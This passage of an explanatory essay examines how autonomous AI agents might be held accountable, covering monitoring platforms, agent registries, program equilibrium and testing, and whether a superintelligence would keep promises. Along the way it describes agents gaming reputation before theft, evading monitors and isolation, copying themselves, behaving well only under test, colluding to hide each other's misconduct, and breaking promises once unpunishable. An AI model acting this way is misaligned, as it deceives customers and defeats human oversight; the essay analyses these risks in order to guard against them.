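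Probation also has to account for how fast software can work. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent could complete many small deals in a few hours, build up a good record and then use it for one large theft. Probation for the first 1,000 deals would hardly delay such an agent. Limiting how much money an agent could hold during its first three months would reduce an honest newcomer's business somewhat, but a thief could not get round the limit by working faster.

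Mistakes in this system harm agents that did nothing wrong, as well as their customers. If thousands of businesses use descendants of one model, a false accusation against a single agent could restrict them all. A record of ancestry would also reveal which model a company uses and when it switched models, which many companies would rather keep secret.

### Preventing the act

Hu and colleagues propose restricting agents in advance instead of punishing them afterwards. Cryptographic proofs would confirm that an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory match what its operator registered, without revealing trade secrets. Software would then continuously check the agent's actions against its declared purpose. If the agent departed from that purpose, the platform would automatically restrict it, isolate it or shut it down.

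Companies already sell parts of such a system. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer. If an agent tries to leave, separate hardware can quarantine it.

These restrictions can work on an agent that has no future, no money and no fear of deletion. But an operator can get around a badly designed limit by making copies. If each agent may spend 100 coins a day, 1,000 copies can spend 100,000, so the limit must apply to all the operator's agents together. The platform then needs to know who the operator is, which again requires registration. The restrictions also don't apply to an agent that runs somewhere else, without the monitoring software.

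Operators also need a reason to accept the restrictions. A platform can exclude those who refuse, and a government can fine them. This approach still relies on penalties, but it applies them to people and companies, who are more likely to respond to them.

Automatic restrictions will sometimes stop honest agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are thefts. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of thefts and wrongly blocks one honest payment in 1,000 would stop 95 thefts and about 1,000 honest payments a day. Hu and colleagues do not say who should compensate the customers whose payments are wrongly blocked. They describe their plan as a change of approach, not a finished design, and expect a continuing contest between monitors and agents that try to evade them.

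In reply to worries about surveillance, they argue that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that a monitor checks whether an agent follows its rules, not what people say through it. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a monitor has to read an email to tell whether it leaks a secret, and an agent that manages someone's bank account and messages leaves a log of that person's life.

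### What governments had done by late 2026

Some existing laws are relevant to these proposals. Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software can govern, and see this as a step towards A-corps. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but it has no rule for attributing such an escape when millions of instances of the model are running.

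Official work on identifying agents was at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft discusses how organisations should identify and control agents that use their systems, and proposes a project to adapt existing methods of managing access. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The draft is mainly about security within organisations, and identifying an agent for that purpose does not settle who must pay if it harms someone outside the organisation.

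Members of the US Congress proposed going further. Senator Mark Warner's plan would create a federal registry of trusted agents, and those agents would have to act in their users' interests much as a trustee does (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI breached the AI company Hugging Face, House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler called for security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). They also called for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and company networks (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*).

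Estonia's government drafted a plan closer to the registers that Hadfield and Koh discuss. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that a person could register an "agent code" so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The first version covered companies and allowed several agents per person, but by October the government had narrowed it to one agent for each individual. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals.

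One code per person would make it simple to find the human behind a registered agent. But registration appears to be voluntary under the draft, so someone who planned to cheat could leave his agent unregistered. The draft would also need a rule for an agent that starts 17 copies of itself, as the one in Arbel and colleagues' story does. The owner could have to answer for every copy if they may all use his code, but if only the original may use it, the 17 copies are unregistered.

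## Can knowing an agent's program replace knowing its past?

If an unregistered agent has no history, a customer can check only the agent itself. This reveals little about a human stranger, but it may be enough for a program. Software is hard to punish partly because people can copy it, but anyone with a copy can also read and test it before making a deal. A merchant in Fustat had to judge an agent by what he had done for other people, whereas a customer with a copy of a program could run it on the proposed deal to see whether it cheats.

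*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes a research agenda on how AI agents could cooperate and describes several ways in which they differ from the people and firms that game theorists usually study. An AI agent may have to deal with an exact copy of itself. Others may be able to read its code. Its designers may make it forget its past, and it may not know whether it is acting in the real world or in a simulation.

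### Two programs that read each other

In one of their examples, two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and does not care about the other town's streets. The table shows the results in thousands of units, with Fund 1's result first.

| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans streets |
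|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 cleans streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cleaning streets counts as defecting. Neither fund can punish the other later, because this is the last of their money.

Now suppose each fund lets a program decide, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Both funds submit a program that gives to climate if the other program is identical and cleans streets otherwise. The programs match, so each fund gets 40. If Fund 1 submits anything else, Fund 2's program cleans streets and Fund 1 gets at most 30. The same is true for Fund 2, so neither gains by changing its program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, although others had described the same program as early as 1984.

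Cooperation is possible here because a fund that changes its program also changes what the other program does. In the merchants' game, permanent retaliation could start only in the next season, so it deterred only patient merchants. The funds need neither patience nor records, because punishment comes in the same deal. Cooperation would still be possible if the funds deleted their programs after the deal, because the funds are the ones that care about the result.

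Being able to read the programs does not guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always clean streets are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. By this theorem, programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

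### Programs that do not match

The two funds would have to submit exactly the same text. In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space would break the match. Writing the same rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", would break it too. Real funds would probably need different code anyway, because they support different causes.

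One repair uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and even if they are written in different programming languages. This follows from Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of similar results for programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. In practice, however, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

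A program can instead run the other program and copy what it does. If both did only this, each would run the other for ever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. If two such programs meet and ε is 1 per cent, each runs an average of 99 simulations, one inside another, before one cooperates outright. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate.

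Suppose Fund 2 submits this program with ε at 1 per cent. Fund 1's results then depend on how often its own program gives to climate:

| Fund 1's program gives to climate | Fund 2's program gives to climate | Fund 1's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% of the time | 40 |
| Half the time | 50.5% of the time | 35.1 |
| Never | 1% of the time | 30.2 |

Fund 1 therefore does best by always cooperating, and it can do so with any program that gives to climate in this situation. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat in a repeated game, where the chance of running another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor. When g = ℓ, cheating brings no gain if 1 − ε is at least g/(1 + g), the same threshold as for the two merchants. A smaller ε can deter cheating when the temptation is greater, but it requires more computing.

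With three players, each program would have to run two others, which would each run two more, and the simulations might never end. Running only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. If program A runs program B and B defects, B may be cheating or punishing program C, the same ambiguity that first-order records had. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving every program the same random numbers, which determine how many rounds to simulate. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

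Agents may also be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), they see only a number that measures how different their decision rules are. In one example, a player who cooperates gives the other 3, and a player who defects gets 1 for itself. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which differs for each agent.

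If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, which makes the gap 0.1. Its agent now defects whenever the error is above 0.8, or 20 per cent of the time, which raises that player's payoff by 0.2. The other agent defects whenever the error is above 0.9, or 10 per cent of the time, which lowers that same player's payoff by 0.3. The player ends up with 2.9, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

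The same paper tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way in a more complicated game. Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect. Others were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to do as well as possible against random opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, these networks then partly cooperated with each other. On average, they got a little over half the possible gain from cooperation.

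Duclaux and colleagues studied how much agents need to know about each other by giving eight simple programs varying amounts of information about their opponents. In one set of tests, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The exact figure depends on these eight programs and on how the researchers measured similarity, but the result shows that a small change in what agents know can have a large effect on whether they cooperate.

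Such cooperation is not always welcome. AI agents used to check each other's work might cooperate by covering up each other's misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other.

### Paying to test an agent

In practice, a customer may have to decide whether a test is worth paying for. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. An honest AI would make a $50,000 profit for her and the company to split. A dishonest one would take the whole $150,000 for the company. Without a test, Alice expects the AI to cheat and leaves her money in the bank. The company then shares the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and learn exactly what it will do.

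If Alice always tested, the company would always be honest, and she could save money by not testing. But if she never tested, the company would cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, she tests five times in six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time.

- Alice gains $16,250 on average whether or not she tests. Blind trust gives her 93 per cent of $25,000 minus 7 per cent of $100,000, and testing gives her 93 per cent of $25,000 minus the $7,000 fee.
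- The company gains $25,000 on average whether or not it cheats, because cheating brings it $150,000 but works only one time in six.

If the test cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still test five times in six. If she tested any less often, the company would profit from cheating every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a cheap enough test can make both sides better off when distrust of the tested agent is the only obstacle to a deal. Even then, there may be an equilibrium in which Alice expects the company to cheat and stays away.

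In other situations, being able to predict someone can do harm. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one of them would keep her share in an account protected by a password. If her partner could simulate her choice of password, he could steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business, so both would lose. Prediction can also hurt the predictor. If two drivers are heading for each other and one knows that the other will foresee his choice and swerve to avoid a crash, he can drive straight on.

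A test is also less useful if the agent makes random choices that nobody can predict. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, assume that a test reveals only how likely the agent is to cheat. In their example, an honest deal earns each side $20,000, cheating costs the customer $100,000 and a test costs $2,000. The agent's owner can have it cheat 16.5 per cent of the time, because a customer who has already paid for a test still gains about $200 on average by trusting it. That gain is less than the cost of the test, so she won't pay for one, and without a test she won't trust the agent.

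Testing becomes worthwhile again if the customer can partially trust the agent and the agent can't detect how much she trusts it. For example, she might use a safer bank, so that an honest deal earns each side only $10,000 and cheating costs her only $25,000. The owner then has to keep the agent honest about 88 per cent of the time, or a customer who tests it will choose partial trust. At that level of honesty, full trust is worth about $6,000 to her, which is more than the test costs. Both sides can then profit, although the owner will still sometimes submit an agent that always cheats.

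### What a test can miss

The program that Alice tests must also be the one that handles her money. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) warn that a company could share fake code or change the code after sharing it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. So a customer who reads an agent's code also needs some assurance that the operator cannot secretly replace it. One possible source is the cryptographic proofs that Hu and colleagues propose for restricting agents in advance.

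Readers must also be able to learn something useful from the code. A forum post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that scientists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a small worm but still mostly do not understand how they work. A tester can run a program without understanding it, but this shows only how the program behaves in the situations tested. Many companies would also want to keep their code secret.

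An agent that can recognise a test can behave well during the test and cheat afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as agents become more capable. A record of real deals is better evidence in this respect, because the agent could have stolen real money. But a test can cover a deal larger than any in the agent's record, so a customer has good reason to check both.

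An agent that cannot recognise a test may behave well even when nobody is testing it. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that copies trading programs into a simulated exchange and fines them real money if they use a banned strategy there. If the regulator has a one-in-two chance of testing an agent once before it trades, the fine must be more than twice what the agent would gain from the strategy in order to deter it, as with Becker's thief.

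An agent that is about to trade may itself find it harder to work out the chance that nobody ever tests it. Some philosophers would say one in two, because that was the chance at the start. Others would say one in three, because a tested agent faces the decision twice and an untested one only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that either answer can lead to good decisions if the agent combines it with the right decision theory, so designers would have to choose the decision theory and the method of assigning probabilities together.

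### Promises that nobody can enforce

A test shows what an agent would do now, but some promises concern what it will do after it has become much more powerful. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI promises that if they let it become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, it will spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse because the AI would break its promise, and they give two reasons why it would.

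The first is that it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake. They think humans evolved a dislike of cheating because our ancestors dealt with the same people again and again, and a simple instinct was easier to evolve than careful calculation of reputation. AI training works differently and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. The second is that nobody could punish a superintelligence, so it would be in the position of a merchant in his final season. They compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

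Even if the AI could bind itself to the promise, that would not help, because people could not tell whether it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who cares only about the average result should pay only if the chance that it works is at least 80 per cent, but dishonest sellers will offer their broken cars to anyone who can't tell the difference. An AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't be sure that the tools worked. FairBot shows how programs can hold each other to cooperation when each can work out what the other will do. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could do something similar, but that humans could not take part.

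They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers trained them to talk like honourable people. But they doubt that a weaker AI can make a promise that binds the superintelligence it will become, and they compare this to the way most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* examines several ways in which AI systems might make their commitments credible, mainly to one another:

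- An AI could redesign itself to be easier to read, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. But it might have set up a way to cheat before the redesign.
- Several AIs could jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether their promises are sincere. This could cost more than the deals are worth.
- AIs could rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many parts, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, B can vouch for A and C to each other.
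- An AI could hand a commitment over to a simple automatic device whose workings are obvious from outside.

These methods do little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares. They would work best between AIs of similar ability, and the post expresses doubt that even those could easily read one another if developers keep using current methods to build them. People could benefit from a powerful judge only if they could know it was honest. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about honour is less secure, because it is a prediction about what training will produce in a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. If they are wrong, a superintelligence might keep its promise, but people would still find it hard to know in advance that it would.

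A deal can also proceed in steps instead of depending on one distant promise. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which two sides take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. An AI that still needs computing power from people has a reason to complete each step. It loses that reason once it could take a step after which it no longer needs people, and the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares reject gives the AI that opportunity at the start.

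They also discuss a case in which another developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. People might then feel they had no choice but to release the first AI, even if there were only a small chance that it would keep its word. But if they would release it whether or not they thought it was honest, it would gain nothing by being honest. By contrast, the matching program in the funds' game secures cooperation only because it would defect against any other program.
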